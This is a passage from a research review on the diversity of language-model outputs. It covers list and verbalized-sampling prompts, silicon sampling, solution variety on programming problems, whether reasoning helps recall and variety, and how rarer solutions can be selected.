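| | Direct | Several turns | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 14.9 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
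| Stories | 22.2 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 57.6 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting. Asking only for a list achieved 59% of that improvement for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes.

Human ratings are stronger evidence that adding the probabilities helps. Raters scored pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For stories, verbalized sampling averaged 3.06, while plain lists averaged 2.76, hardly above the 2.74 for direct prompting. Verbalized sampling also scored higher than lists for poems (2.39 to 2.07), but only slightly higher for jokes (3.01 to 2.93).

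Lists and verbalized sampling also performed similarly on factual questions with at least 20 correct answers, such as "Name a US state". In 100 responses per question, direct prompting produced 10% of the correct answers, lists 64% and verbalized sampling 67%. About 4% of the responses were wrong with each of the other two methods, compared with almost none with direct prompting.

Verbalized sampling lowered quality somewhat in the creative tasks. A judge model's scores, which mostly averaged in the 60s, fell by 4.3 points for two smaller models and by 2.7 for two larger ones. The larger models also gained about 1.5 times as much diversity as the smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues found that quality declined if they asked for too many responses at once, so they usually made several requests for short lists. Users can also ask only for responses with a probability below a threshold. With Gemini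 2.5 Flash, lower thresholds produced more varied writing.

Later studies also found that it helps to ask for several answers. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, by Luo, King and colleagues, compared sets of five responses to 100 prompts from an existing benchmark. All five responses differed for 85% of the prompts with verbalized sampling, 82% with human responses and 15% with ordinary prompting. But the study counted responses as different if an embedding model put them in separate clusters, and this method can separate texts that share an idea. The comparison also did not include plain lists.

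In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), asking for all the answers in one plain list produced more varied sets than asking for one or two at a time. Asking for several answers at once clearly helps, but the evidence that stated probabilities add anything is weaker, and any benefit may depend on the task.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model that repeats one answer may still be able to list many. Jang and colleagues tested this difference directly in their work on *silicon sampling*, which uses language models in place of people in surveys and treats each call to the model as one person's answer.

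Their main model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024 and is several generations old. They gave it a target distribution, such as "A 70% of the time and B 30%", and asked for one answer per call, 200 times at temperature 1. They measured the error with the *total variation distance*,

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s |P(s) - Q(s)|,$$

which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is zero for a perfect match and one for two distributions that have no answers in common.

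With the 70–30 target, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls, for an error of 0.30. When Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. For another target, which required 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4, it always answered 1. The model evidently used the instruction to choose its answer, but put nearly all the probability on one option.

They then tried ten prompts on five targets:

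| Request | Average error |
|---|---|
| One answer | 0.52 |
| One answer, with four kinds of correction or rewording | 0.47 to 0.52 |
| One answer, after 20 examples in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| One answer, with two kinds of step-by-step instructions | 0.43 and 0.48 |
| A list of 20 answers | 0.03 |
| The probability of each answer | 0.03 |

None of the corrections worked, including telling the model how often it had given each answer and naming mode collapse as the problem. For the last row, the researchers used ordinary software to draw 200 answers from the stated probabilities, and the error in that row could be due entirely to chance.

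This comparison makes description look easier than it usually is, because the prompt already contained the target probabilities and the model only had to repeat them. Writing a list of 20 takes a little more work, since the model has to turn 70% into 14 items.

For a fair coin, the model alternated heads and tails, and the order of the items was nearly the same in all ten lists that Jang and colleagues examined for each target, so the lists were not 20 random draws. Alternating gives exactly ten heads in 20, which real coin flips would do only about 18% of the time. The model seems to construct a sequence with the right totals, which it can do because its earlier answers are in its context. When the researchers asked for a "list" of one answer, the errors returned to between 0.30 and 0.60. With two answers, the errors fell sharply on most targets, and with ten they were at most 0.05.

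A person who asks for a list and always takes the first item may still get the default solution. To benefit from the variety, they need to choose from the whole list themselves or have a program pick an item at random.

The same pattern appeared in five other models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Lists of 20 missed the target by at most 0.05 in all 25 combinations of model and target, while single answers missed by more than 0.20 in 21 of them. The models' average errors with single answers ranged from 0.29 for GPT-5.4 to 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama, and most did better than GPT-4o. When choosing a number between 1 and 100, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer only 11% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 in every call.

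Base models came closer to the targets than tuned models when giving single answers. Three base models had average errors of 0.19 or 0.20, compared with 0.34 to 0.54 for their tuned versions. In OLMo 2, an earlier version of Olmo 3, the error rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B could already produce fairly accurate lists, so this ability doesn't come from post-training alone.

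A better test of the model's knowledge used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, without giving the true distribution of answers in the prompt. Jang and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to answer each question as 100 people who differed in such traits as age, income and politics. These answers missed the real survey results by 0.46 on average. In a smaller check that repeated each combination of person and question 50 times, the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations.

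Asking the model once for the probability of each answer reduced the error to 0.22, and verbalized sampling reduced it to 0.23. Even on the 25 questions where the model's descriptions were least accurate, their error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the simulated people. The model therefore contains useful information about answers that it rarely gives. Its descriptions are still far from exact, since an error of 0.22 means that more than a fifth of the probability is misplaced.

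Multiple-choice questions also supply all the answers. A model can assign a reasonable probability to "strongly disagree" because the option is in the prompt. When someone asks for an algorithm or a story, the model has to come up with the alternatives itself.

### A thousand programming problems

Jangra and Muresan tested how well models do this in code. They took 1,000 problems from programming contests, with a median of 25 correct human solutions each, and had 24 models write 50 C++ programs for every problem. They compared only the programs that passed the tests.

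To measure variety, they used the *Vendi score*, an effective number that allows for partial similarity. If $K$ is a table of the similarities between $n$ programs, with ones on the diagonal, the score is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$. The score is 1 if the programs are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common. Two programs with a similarity of 0.5 count as about 1.75 solutions.

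With ordinary prompting, Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most varied model. In samples of equal size, it scored 4.2 and the human solutions scored 13.3, so it reached about 31% of human diversity. (Some weak models reached a higher percentage, for instance 68% for Llama 3.1 8B. But they solved few problems and had fewer correct programs for each, and the human score falls in small samples because it can't exceed the number of programs.)

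The models also tended to choose what most people chose. For each problem, Jangra and Muresan picked two human solutions that used different algorithms. The models' preferences between the two correlated with those of human programmers at 0.695 on average. Because different models tend to favour the same solutions, combining them has limited benefit. A pool of programs from all 24 models scored 6.7, higher than any single model with ordinary prompting but lower than one model with a better prompt.

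To find a better prompt, the researchers tried three open models with different temperatures and two kinds of request. With verbalized sampling, they asked for five solutions at a time, in ten separate calls. With *iterative generation*, they showed the model its earlier programs and asked for a "fundamentally different" algorithm, up to five programs per conversation, in ten conversations. The table gives the Vendi score, with the share of all programs that were correct in brackets:

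| | Phi-4 | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.2 | 1.9 (34%) | 3.5 (45%) | 3.4 (77%) |
| Temperature 0.8 | 3.2 (31%) | 4.2 (45%) | 4.1 (77%) |
| Temperature 1.2 | 3.7 (28%) | 4.7 (43%) | 4.6 (76%) |
| Verbalized sampling | 3.6 (23%) | 5.8 (38%) | 7.5 (73%) |
| Iterative generation | 4.2 (24%) | 6.2 (45%) | 8.8 (74%) |

For Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three, iterative generation more than doubled the score and lowered correctness by about 3 percentage points. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 had a much smaller effect. On the 412 problems for which both people and the model had at least 25 correct programs, iterative generation reached 70.5% of human diversity, the best result in the study.

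The weaker models lost more correct programs and gained less from these prompts. Phi-4 lost about a quarter of its correct programs with either prompt, and its score with verbalized sampling was no better than at temperature 1.2. In a separate comparison with ten programs per problem, Gemma 4 E4B averaged 8.0 correct programs with ordinary prompting and 3.3 with verbalized sampling. Asking a weak model for variety can therefore leave fewer usable solutions to choose from.

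Iterative generation did better here than verbalized sampling, although asking over several turns did worse than asking for a list in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues asked only for "another joke", while the programming prompt ruled out every approach shown so far and suggested ways to differ, such as using another data structure. Jangra and Muresan did not test a plain list, so their results don't show whether the probabilities in verbalized sampling helped.

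### Asking for a particular approach

Jangra and Muresan also checked whether the models could reproduce both of the chosen human solutions to a problem. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labelled each program's general approach (such as greedy search or dynamic programming), its techniques and its data structures. The table shows how often ten programs included a match for both human solutions. The model is Gemma 4 31B, and the last column uses other people's programs for the same problems:

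| The two solutions differ in | Ordinary prompt | Verbalized sampling | Iterative generation | Both approaches named | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General approach | 28% | 50% | 61% | 47% | 70% |
| Technique | 22% | 32% | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Data structure | 10% | 18% | 23% | 16% | 80% |

Asking for something different produced many of the missing approaches, even though the prompt didn't name them. It worked much less well for data structures, perhaps because the prompt asked for fundamental differences and a new data structure can seem like a detail.

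Naming an approach in the prompt did not reliably make the model use it. When the prompt specified the model's default approach, the share of programs that matched it rose from 91.5% to 93.8%. When it specified the other human approach, the share rose from 15.4% to only 34.7%. In Narula and colleagues' simpler tasks, naming an algorithm had almost always worked. Contest problems are harder, and a label such as "greedy, prefix sum, vector" leaves most of the solution for the model to work out. Labelling errors probably aren't the main reason for the low match rate, because with the same labelling, programs matched the default more than 90% of the time.

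### How far to trust the similarity score

The Vendi score's reliability depends on how well the similarities between programs are measured. Jangra and Muresan measured them with an embedding model they had trained on other language models' judgements of about 14,000 pairs of programs. On new pairs, the embedding model's results agreed only moderately with the judgements of a panel of six language models. Given one pair the panel had labelled different and one it had labelled similar, the embedding model ranked the two correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three of the six panel models had also supplied the training labels, so the test was not fully independent.

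A check against human judgement used 30 pairs of Python programs from another study. The average similarity was 0.65 for the 17 pairs with different algorithms and 0.87 for the six pairs that used the same algorithm in different code. The measure therefore separated the two groups on average, though the sample was very small. People also find such comparisons hard. In earlier research cited by Jangra and Muresan, human annotators agreed much less about pairs of programs with very different text than about pairs with more similar text.

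Small differences also add up in a large set. If 25 programs all have a similarity of 0.7 to one another, the set scores about 4.6 even if every program uses the same algorithm. A human score of 13 therefore does not mean that people found 13 algorithms. Some of the gap between human and model scores may reflect coding habits, because the human programs have many authors and each model has one style.

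The choice of problems may also widen the gap. Jangra and Muresan selected problems for which they had found two human solutions that judge models classified as different, so the benchmark favours problems that people solve in different ways. The comparison between prompts is more reliable than the comparison with people because it uses the same models and problems. The matches in the previous table also support the comparison between prompts, without relying on the embedding model.

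### Asking for originality

Instead of asking for several answers, a user can ask for one unusual answer. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with metaphors on twelve subjects, using 15 models and 50 separate responses for each combination. They compared the plain prompt, "Write a metaphor about time" (or another subject), with five others:

- one that asked for a "creative" metaphor
- one that asked for an original, memorable metaphor without clichés
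- one that suggested drawing on an unexpected domain
- one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery
- one that told it to consider what most language models would write, then do something else.

All five raised embedding diversity, and the poet prompt raised it most. With that prompt, the *effective rank* of the responses, roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary, rose from 17.4 to 28.9 for one model and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all the models together. Longer answers can't explain this, because the poet prompt produced the shortest ones.

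The gain in ideas was much smaller. The researchers again used a language model's labels to count the effective number of ideas, which rose from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt and to 3.97 with the instruction to avoid what other models would write. Neither change was statistically significant. Most of the measured diversity could therefore come from more varied wording and imagery for the same few ideas.

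Schaeffer and colleagues did find that the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. But the share of responses it could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those responses might contain new ideas that the count missed, or they might just be obscure. Measuring their quality would help to tell the two apart, but the researchers did not do this.

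Rewording the question for each call may increase variety more than adding the same adjective every time. Jang and colleagues asked four small models open survey questions, such as which problem facing the country matters most, and drew one of ten paraphrases for each call. This raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 nats on average, which multiplies the effective number of answers by about 2.7. Random changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. Paraphrasing, like shuffling the facts in a puzzle, gives a model that strongly favours one answer a different starting point each time.

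### The same list for everyone

A list of alternatives helps the person who reads it, but someone else who makes the same request may get nearly the same list. Luo and colleagues sent GPT-5.1 the same request 1,000 times, asking for five interesting battlefields in world history. The model avoided repetition within each list, but the roughly 5,000 entries contained only 19 different battlefields, all in Europe and America, including Waterloo and Gettysburg.

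To break this pattern, Luo and colleagues added random material to every request. They put a phrase such as "Related to FOOD" before the prompt and started each sentence of the answer with three random letters from a common word. The same 1,000 requests then produced 1,307 different battlefields, and 98% of the answers were still relevant. Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for new ones was less effective than the random additions.

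Prompting also seems unable to recover some of a base model's variety. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, Zhang and colleagues found that after preference tuning, direct requests kept only 24% of the base model's diversity in poems, and verbalized sampling kept 67%. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that replacing some of a tuned model's layers with the original ones from pretraining made its answers more varied with the same verbalized-sampling prompt. Precision stayed high in all three model families tested.

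Longer lists can include rarer solutions, but some of the extra answers are poor. Liu and colleagues asked 18 open models for 50 answers to each of a large set of real chat requests and scored every distinct answer for quality. The best single model overall was a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, one of the smallest tested. It gave about 43 distinct answers per request, compared with 28 for a model picked at random, but their average quality was lower (3.0 compared with 3.7).

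## Does reasoning before answering recover rarer solutions?

When a model lists several answers, each one changes the odds of the next. Reasoning tokens also come before the final answer, so they could lead the model away from its default answer. They might help it recall knowledge it rarely uses, compare several approaches before choosing one, or reach different answers on different runs.

A model can get better at recalling and comparing without giving more varied answers. Researchers call the reasoning tokens in one reply its *trace*. If $x$ is the prompt and $c$ is a trace, the probability of a final solution $s$ is

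$$P(s \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, P(s \mid x, c).$$

Traces can differ greatly and mention many solutions, but if nearly all of them end with the same one, the final answers will be as repetitive as ever. Here is an invented example:

| | Final answers without reasoning | Traces that mention it | Final answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach A | 70% | 100% | 85% |
| Approach B | 25% | 80% | 12% |
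| Approach C | 5% | 60% | 3% |

The model now mentions approach C in most of its traces but chooses it less often than before. The effective number of approaches falls from 1.8 to 1.4.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

Reasoning most clearly helps with recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate facts that a model never learned (empty shelves) from facts that it learned but fails to retrieve (lost keys).

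To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to that fact. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact without reasoning, and passing either test was enough. To check recall, they removed the text and asked four short questions. Two went in the same direction as the article, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two went in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it passed all four. Passing meant getting more than half of eight responses right.

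GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. With reasoning, they failed to recall only 11% to 12%. Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and fewer than 20% of the facts they did not seem to have stored.

It helped most where recall was weakest:

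| Stored facts | Recalled without reasoning | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, most-viewed fifth of pages | 84.6% | 11.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, least-viewed fifth of pages | 63.3% | 20.1 points |
| GPT-5, same direction as the article | 82.9% | 12 points |
| GPT-5, reverse direction | 74% | 19 points |

Prompting models to think step by step did not narrow the gap between popular and obscure facts for GPT-4.1-mini or the Gemma 3 models, which are not trained to reason.

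The number of lost keys depends partly on how storage and recall are defined. If a model had an 80% chance of passing any single test, it would pass at least one of two 96% of the time but all four only 41% of the time. Many facts would count as stored but not recalled even if storage and recall were equally reliable. This matters less for measuring the benefit of reasoning, because the model answered the same four questions with and without it. Still, some facts just below the pass mark would cross it by luck on a second attempt.

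A rare fact in this study also differs from a rare solution, because it concerns an obscure subject but the question about it still has only one right answer.

### How reasoning helps recall

Drawing more samples doesn't seem to fully replace reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave three models two sets of 1,000 factual questions, with reasoning on or off, and drew up to 100 answers to each question. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The gap often widened as the number of samples grew, so reasoning produced correct answers that 100 direct attempts had missed.

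Part of the benefit comes from extra computation, whatever the trace contains. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, which suggests that length mattered, not just being in reasoning mode. On the first set, the benefit shrank once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

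The rest of the gain seems to come from recalling related facts. The researchers extracted the facts from each trace, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. This preserved most of the gain. Recalling facts also carries a risk, since traces that contained false facts were much more likely to end in a wrong answer.

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that forcing three reasoning models to leave their traces empty lowered their scores on two sets of trivia questions by an average of 6.9 points. GPT-OSS-20B lost 14.9 points on one set, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters lost less than one point. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on trivia using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which raised its score from 60.1% to 70.0%. In many of the questions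 it newly got right, the correct answer appeared earlier in the trace, so better recall doesn't require a wider search.

### Reliable answers are less varied

Reasoning could improve recall just by making a model's guesses more varied, since varied guesses are more likely to include a correct one. Calderon and colleagues checked this by counting how many of the eight responses to each question were correct. If reasoning only added variety, more questions should get at least one correct response, but fewer should get correct responses nearly every time.

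This pattern appeared in three sizes of Gemma 3 prompted to think step by step. In six models trained to reason, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both numbers rose. These models became more consistent, so variety can't be the main explanation. The study can't establish that the training caused the difference, because the two groups also differ in size, data and much else.

Consistency helps with a factual question because it removes only wrong answers. When a question has several right answers, the same consistency could strengthen the model's preference for its default solution. The models in Hou and Tang's puzzles behaved as if they searched in a fixed order and stopped at the first solution. A model that searched this way more carefully would return that solution even more often. One of their main models, Qwen3-1.7B, still had a strong default with reasoning switched on.

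Newer models also show no general gain in variety from more reasoning. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, people and three models solved 100 puzzles with three to eight solutions each, such as finding a shortest path through a maze. The researchers measured variety as entropy divided by its maximum, which ranges from 0 for a single answer to 1 for an even spread. People averaged 0.82. With reasoning effort set to low, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.29, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 and Claude Opus 4.8 0.48. On a puzzle with six solutions, 0.82 would mean about 4.3 equally common answers and 0.29 about 1.7.

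Raising the effort to medium generally lowered the average entropy, but the effect depended on the puzzle. Claude's answers became more varied on mazes and less varied on Sudoku. The study did not test higher settings.

### Olmo 3 with its reasoning switched off

Karouzos and colleagues ran a more direct test by removing the reasoning from Olmo 3 Think to see whether variety returned. The model's final answers had lost most of the base model's diversity during fine-tuning on demonstrations. The researchers inserted an empty reasoning trace before each answer, so the model had to respond immediately.

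Accuracy fell by 8% on IFEval, 18% on GSM8K and 32% on both HumanEval and a set of geometry problems. The embedding diversity of the final answers hardly changed, and the result was the same for the versions saved after each stage of post-training. The largest exceptions were increases in diversity of 0.025 on IFEval and 0.046 on stories, or roughly a sixth and a seventh of the diversity the model had lost since the base version. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reasoning may push stories towards standard plots.

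So written reasoning probably isn't why Think's answers are so alike. But Think was trained to answer after reasoning, not after an empty trace, so the experiment can't show how the same base model would behave if its developers had trained it to answer directly. It also can't show whether reasoning would make the answers of a model with different training more varied.

The diversity scores also exclude the reasoning traces, so two replies that solve an equation by different methods but end with the same short explanation would count as nearly identical. Someone who wants several methods may be most interested in those differences.

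Without reasoning, Think's answers to mathematical problems contradicted one another more often, although their embedding diversity stayed the same. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as a greater variety of wrong answers. If so, the extra mistakes could have kept overall diversity the same even if the correct answers became less varied.

Switching reasoning off doesn't always stop it, either. According to *Thinking Inertia* (2026), which covers six models, they often write out their reasoning in the visible answer when their thinking mode is off. They do so more for open-ended questions than for multiple-choice or yes-or-no ones, so on/off comparisons may be least reliable on the tasks where variety matters most. (On ModeBench, disabling reasoning had mixed effects.)

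### Stories with and without reasoning

Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared plots instead of whole texts. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum and had each model write two stories per prompt. They then gave a small model, trained for the task, a reference story and two others written for the same prompt, and it picked the one whose plot was more similar to the reference story's. *Self-similarity* is how often the small model picked the other story by the reference story's author when that story was one of the options.

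Qwen3's plots became more alike when reasoning was switched on, with self-similarity rising from 83.5% to 89.8%. Thennal and Hatzel report the opposite for OLMo 3.1, with less self-similarity in the reasoning model, but they print the two OLMo figures, 93.5% and 89.8%, in an order that contradicts this description, so the direction of the OLMo difference is uncertain.

The two comparisons also differ in design. Qwen3 is a single model whose reasoning can be turned on or off, while the OLMo comparison uses two separately trained models, Think and Instruct, so any difference between them could come from their training data. The judge agreed with human readers only 77% of the time. Thennal and Hatzel conclude that reasoning has at most a mild effect that depends on the model family. An effect of 4 to 6 points in either direction is small compared with the gap between models and people in their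 main comparison, where most models had a self-similarity of 80% to 90% and people had 31%, though that comparison used a different judging method.

### Options raised and then dropped

A model might generate an unusual solution in its reasoning trace and then reject it in favour of the familiar one. If this happened often, users could find rarer solutions by reading the traces.

Some indirect evidence suggests that this happens. Gekhman and colleagues noticed that reasoning traces for factual questions tend to list candidate answers. In *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people mark the candidate answers in mathematical traces, along with the points where a model changes its line of thought. Models whose traces contained more of both tended to be more accurate, though this is only a correlation.

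Liang and colleagues then trained models to vary their thinking within a single trace. In addition to rewards for a correct final answer and the right format, they gave a reward of the form

$$R_{\text{div}} = w_1(A + T) + w_2 U + w_3 C,$$

where $A$ is the number of candidate answers, $T$ the number of changes in approach, $U$ the number of different candidates and $C$ the number of correct ones. Each count has a maximum, so the model can't keep earning more by adding candidates forever.

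The trained models beat models trained with ordinary GRPO on both single-try accuracy and pass@k. According to human annotators, the trained models recovered more often from a wrong first attempt and were less likely to discard a correct answer they had already found, as ordinary reasoning models sometimes do.

But these problems have one correct final answer, so most of the different candidates in a trace must be wrong. The reward encourages a model to try several answers before settling on the right one, and this could easily make its final answers more uniform. Neither study measured how often a model mentions a valid but uncommon solution and then returns the default. Measuring this would require problems with known sets of solutions, like Hou and Tang's puzzles, and a count of the solutions in each trace.

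Reasoning also often leaves the final decision unchanged. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that, for 70% to 97% of prompts, switching reasoning on did not change whether models refused or complied. Many decisions would match anyway with only two possible outcomes, so this is weak evidence about problems with dozens of solutions.

### Changing how the reasoning starts

The first few tokens of a trace can affect everything after them. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), opening a trace with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led models to check their work and revisit earlier steps, while other openings could lead to a direct chain of steps. Varying these openings partly restored the range of problems the models could solve over many attempts.

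In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) changed the language of the whole reasoning trace. They began each trace with "Okay, the user is asking" in one of 15 languages, then added an English phrase after the trace so that the final answer would be in English. Four models answered each of 100 open-ended questions 15 times at temperature 0.6. A classifier grouped equivalent answers, and the diversity score is the number of groups divided by 15. A judge model scored the quality of the answers out of 100.

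| Model | Diversity, English reasoning | Diversity, average of 14 other languages | Quality, English | Quality, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6% | 36.0% | 96.8 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2% | 31.5% | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0% | 40.3% | 97.4 | 95.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 38.3% | 46.0% | 95.8 | 93.6 |

When the models reasoned in English, 15 answers contained about four to six distinct ones. Reasoning in another language added about one more. The average embedding similarity fell by only 1.0 to 2.6 points out of 100. Reasoning in Hebrew raised Qwen3-8B's diversity score to 41.3%, while Chinese barely changed it. Hebrew also reduced quality the most, lowering the DeepSeek model's score to 89.2.

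Using a different language for each of the 15 answers increased variety further, and this advantage grew with more samples. Like shuffling the facts in a puzzle, it starts each run from a different place. But using a single language other than English also helped, even though every run then began with the same words. Xu and Zhang found larger gains for languages whose internal representations in the model were further from those of English. One possible reason is that post-training has sharpened reasoning less in languages it rarely uses. This would fit the low scores for English and Chinese, but not the low score for Malay.

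This experiment shows that a change in the reasoning trace can affect the final answer. Because every run included reasoning, the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning in English gives more or less variety than answering directly.

### Reasoning before writing a list

Zhang and colleagues combined step-by-step reasoning with verbalized sampling. Their prompt told the model to think step by step and then give five responses with probabilities. The scores are embedding diversity, as a percentage:

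| | Direct | Step by step | Verbalized sampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 12.2 | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 23.2 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 39.9 | 62.5 | 62.9 |

Step-by-step reasoning alone hardly changed the variety of poems and stories, though it made jokes more varied. Similar instructions also did little to make GPT-4o choose at random in Jang and colleagues' tests. Adding this reasoning to verbalized sampling raised diversity by another 3.9 points for poems and 3.5 for stories, but only 0.4 for jokes.

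The combination also avoided the loss in quality that verbalized sampling caused on its own. Compared with direct prompting, the judge's score rose by 1.6 points for the two larger models and fell by only 0.1 for the two smaller ones. The combination also increased diversity more for the larger models, by 15.4 points compared with 6.8 for the smaller ones.

A model asked for five different responses can use its reasoning to plan how they will differ, while a model asked for only one can use it to find the response that seems best. This explanation fits the results for poems and stories, but Zhang and colleagues did not test reasoning with a plain list that leaves out probabilities, so they can't separate the effect of planning a list from that of stating probabilities.

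### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree about whether reasoning widens or narrows the range of final answers, but they don't all test the same kind of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues found more consistent answers in models trained to reason and less consistent answers in Gemma 3, which reasoned only because it was prompted to. Zhang and colleagues also used prompts, so the gain they found for jokes may not carry over to the reasoning that a model produces by default.

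The starting point of the reasoning also matters. Karouzos and colleagues removed reasoning from a model that had already narrowed during training, and the puzzle study compared two amounts of reasoning. Neither study varied the direction of the reasoning between runs. The clearest gains came when researchers varied it by using another language or asking for a set of different responses.

The findings may also conflict partly because studies use different measures. Pass@k, embedding diversity and the number of distinct answers don't always rise and fall together. A fairer comparison would test one model on problems with several known solutions, vary only the reasoning, and count the valid solutions separately in the reasoning traces and the final answers.

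## Are the rarer solutions better, and can they be picked out?

Asking a model for a list of solutions, shuffling the prompt, or having the model reason in another language can produce solutions it rarely gives. These are useful only if some are better than the default solution and someone can tell which ones.

There is little reason to expect a rare solution to be better on average. Popularity is some evidence of quality, although habit and old tutorials also affect what is popular. Many rare solutions are mistakes, because there are usually far more ways to get a problem wrong than right. Good and bad story openings appeared close together hundreds of places down Qwen3.5's ranking. The small OLMo 2 model that gave the most useful range of answers to chat requests gave worse answers on average.

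But someone who compares several candidates cares more about the best of them than the average. Suppose the default scores 70 out of 100. Rare solutions average 50, but one in ten scores 90 and the rest score below 70. A rare solution picked at random scores 20 points less than the default on average. Someone who can try ten rare solutions and recognise the best has a 65% chance of finding one that scores 90. If they use the default when they don't find one, they average 83.

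### When the familiar choice is the wrong one

Python suits many projects but not a fast trading platform, and the same thing can happen on a smaller scale inside a single program. Suppose a program has to find the ten highest readings from a sensor. The familiar Python solution sorts all the readings and takes the first ten:

```python
top = sorted(readings, reverse=True)[:10]
```

A less familiar one goes through the readings one at a time and keeps only the ten highest so far:

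```python
top = heapq.nlargest(10, readings)
```

With a thousand readings, both finish almost instantly, and more people can understand the first. With a billion readings from a file, the first has to hold them all in memory, which takes about 32 gigabytes in Python. If they are in random order, sorting them also takes nearly 30 billion comparisons. The second compares each new reading with the lowest of the ten it holds and discards nearly all of them after that one comparison. It needs little more than a billion comparisons and enough memory for ten numbers.

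Suppose the requirement changes again, to the ten highest readings *of the past hour*, updated continuously. The second solution fails because it has discarded every reading outside the top ten, so when an old high reading expires, the program has nothing to replace it with. This version needs a third approach that stores all the readings from the past hour. Each approach is best for a different requirement, and its popularity doesn't indicate which one.

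A user can at least put a memory limit or a time window in the prompt, but it is harder to get a model to suggest newer tools. If a library appeared after the model's training data ends, the model can't recommend it by name except by accident, and drawing more samples won't help, so the user has to supply the documentation. If the library appeared shortly before, the model has seen few examples of it and may use it incorrectly, so the better tool can still lead to a worse program.

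### Producing a solution and choosing it

A better solution reaches the user only if the model produces it and someone or something then chooses it:

$$P(\text{returned}) = P(\text{among the candidates}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{among the candidates}).$$

For example, a solution with a 5% chance per draw has about a 40% chance of appearing among ten candidates. If the selection method then picks it 60% of the time, the user gets it in 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, of cases. Perfect selection would raise this only to 40%, and unlimited drawing, with selection unchanged, only to 60%. (Pass@k measures the first factor alone.)

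If the method picks one of the ten at random, the user gets the better solution 5% of the time, exactly as often as with a single draw. All the benefit of the extra candidates comes from choosing well among them, and a larger set can make choosing harder:

| Draws | Better solution appears | Chosen if it appears | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| 20 | 64% | 60% | 38% |
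| 20 | 64% | 35% | 22% |

Selection errors can also leave the user worse off than if they had always taken the default. Suppose the better solution scores 90, the default 70 and a poor candidate 40. If the method returns the better solution 24% of the time, the default 56% and a poor one 20%, the average score is 68.8, compared with 70 for always taking the default.

### When a program does the choosing

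For some problems, a program can test each candidate, for example by running it, timing it or checking a proof. The best candidate can then be picked almost perfectly on whatever the program measures, and a wide search needs little besides computing time.

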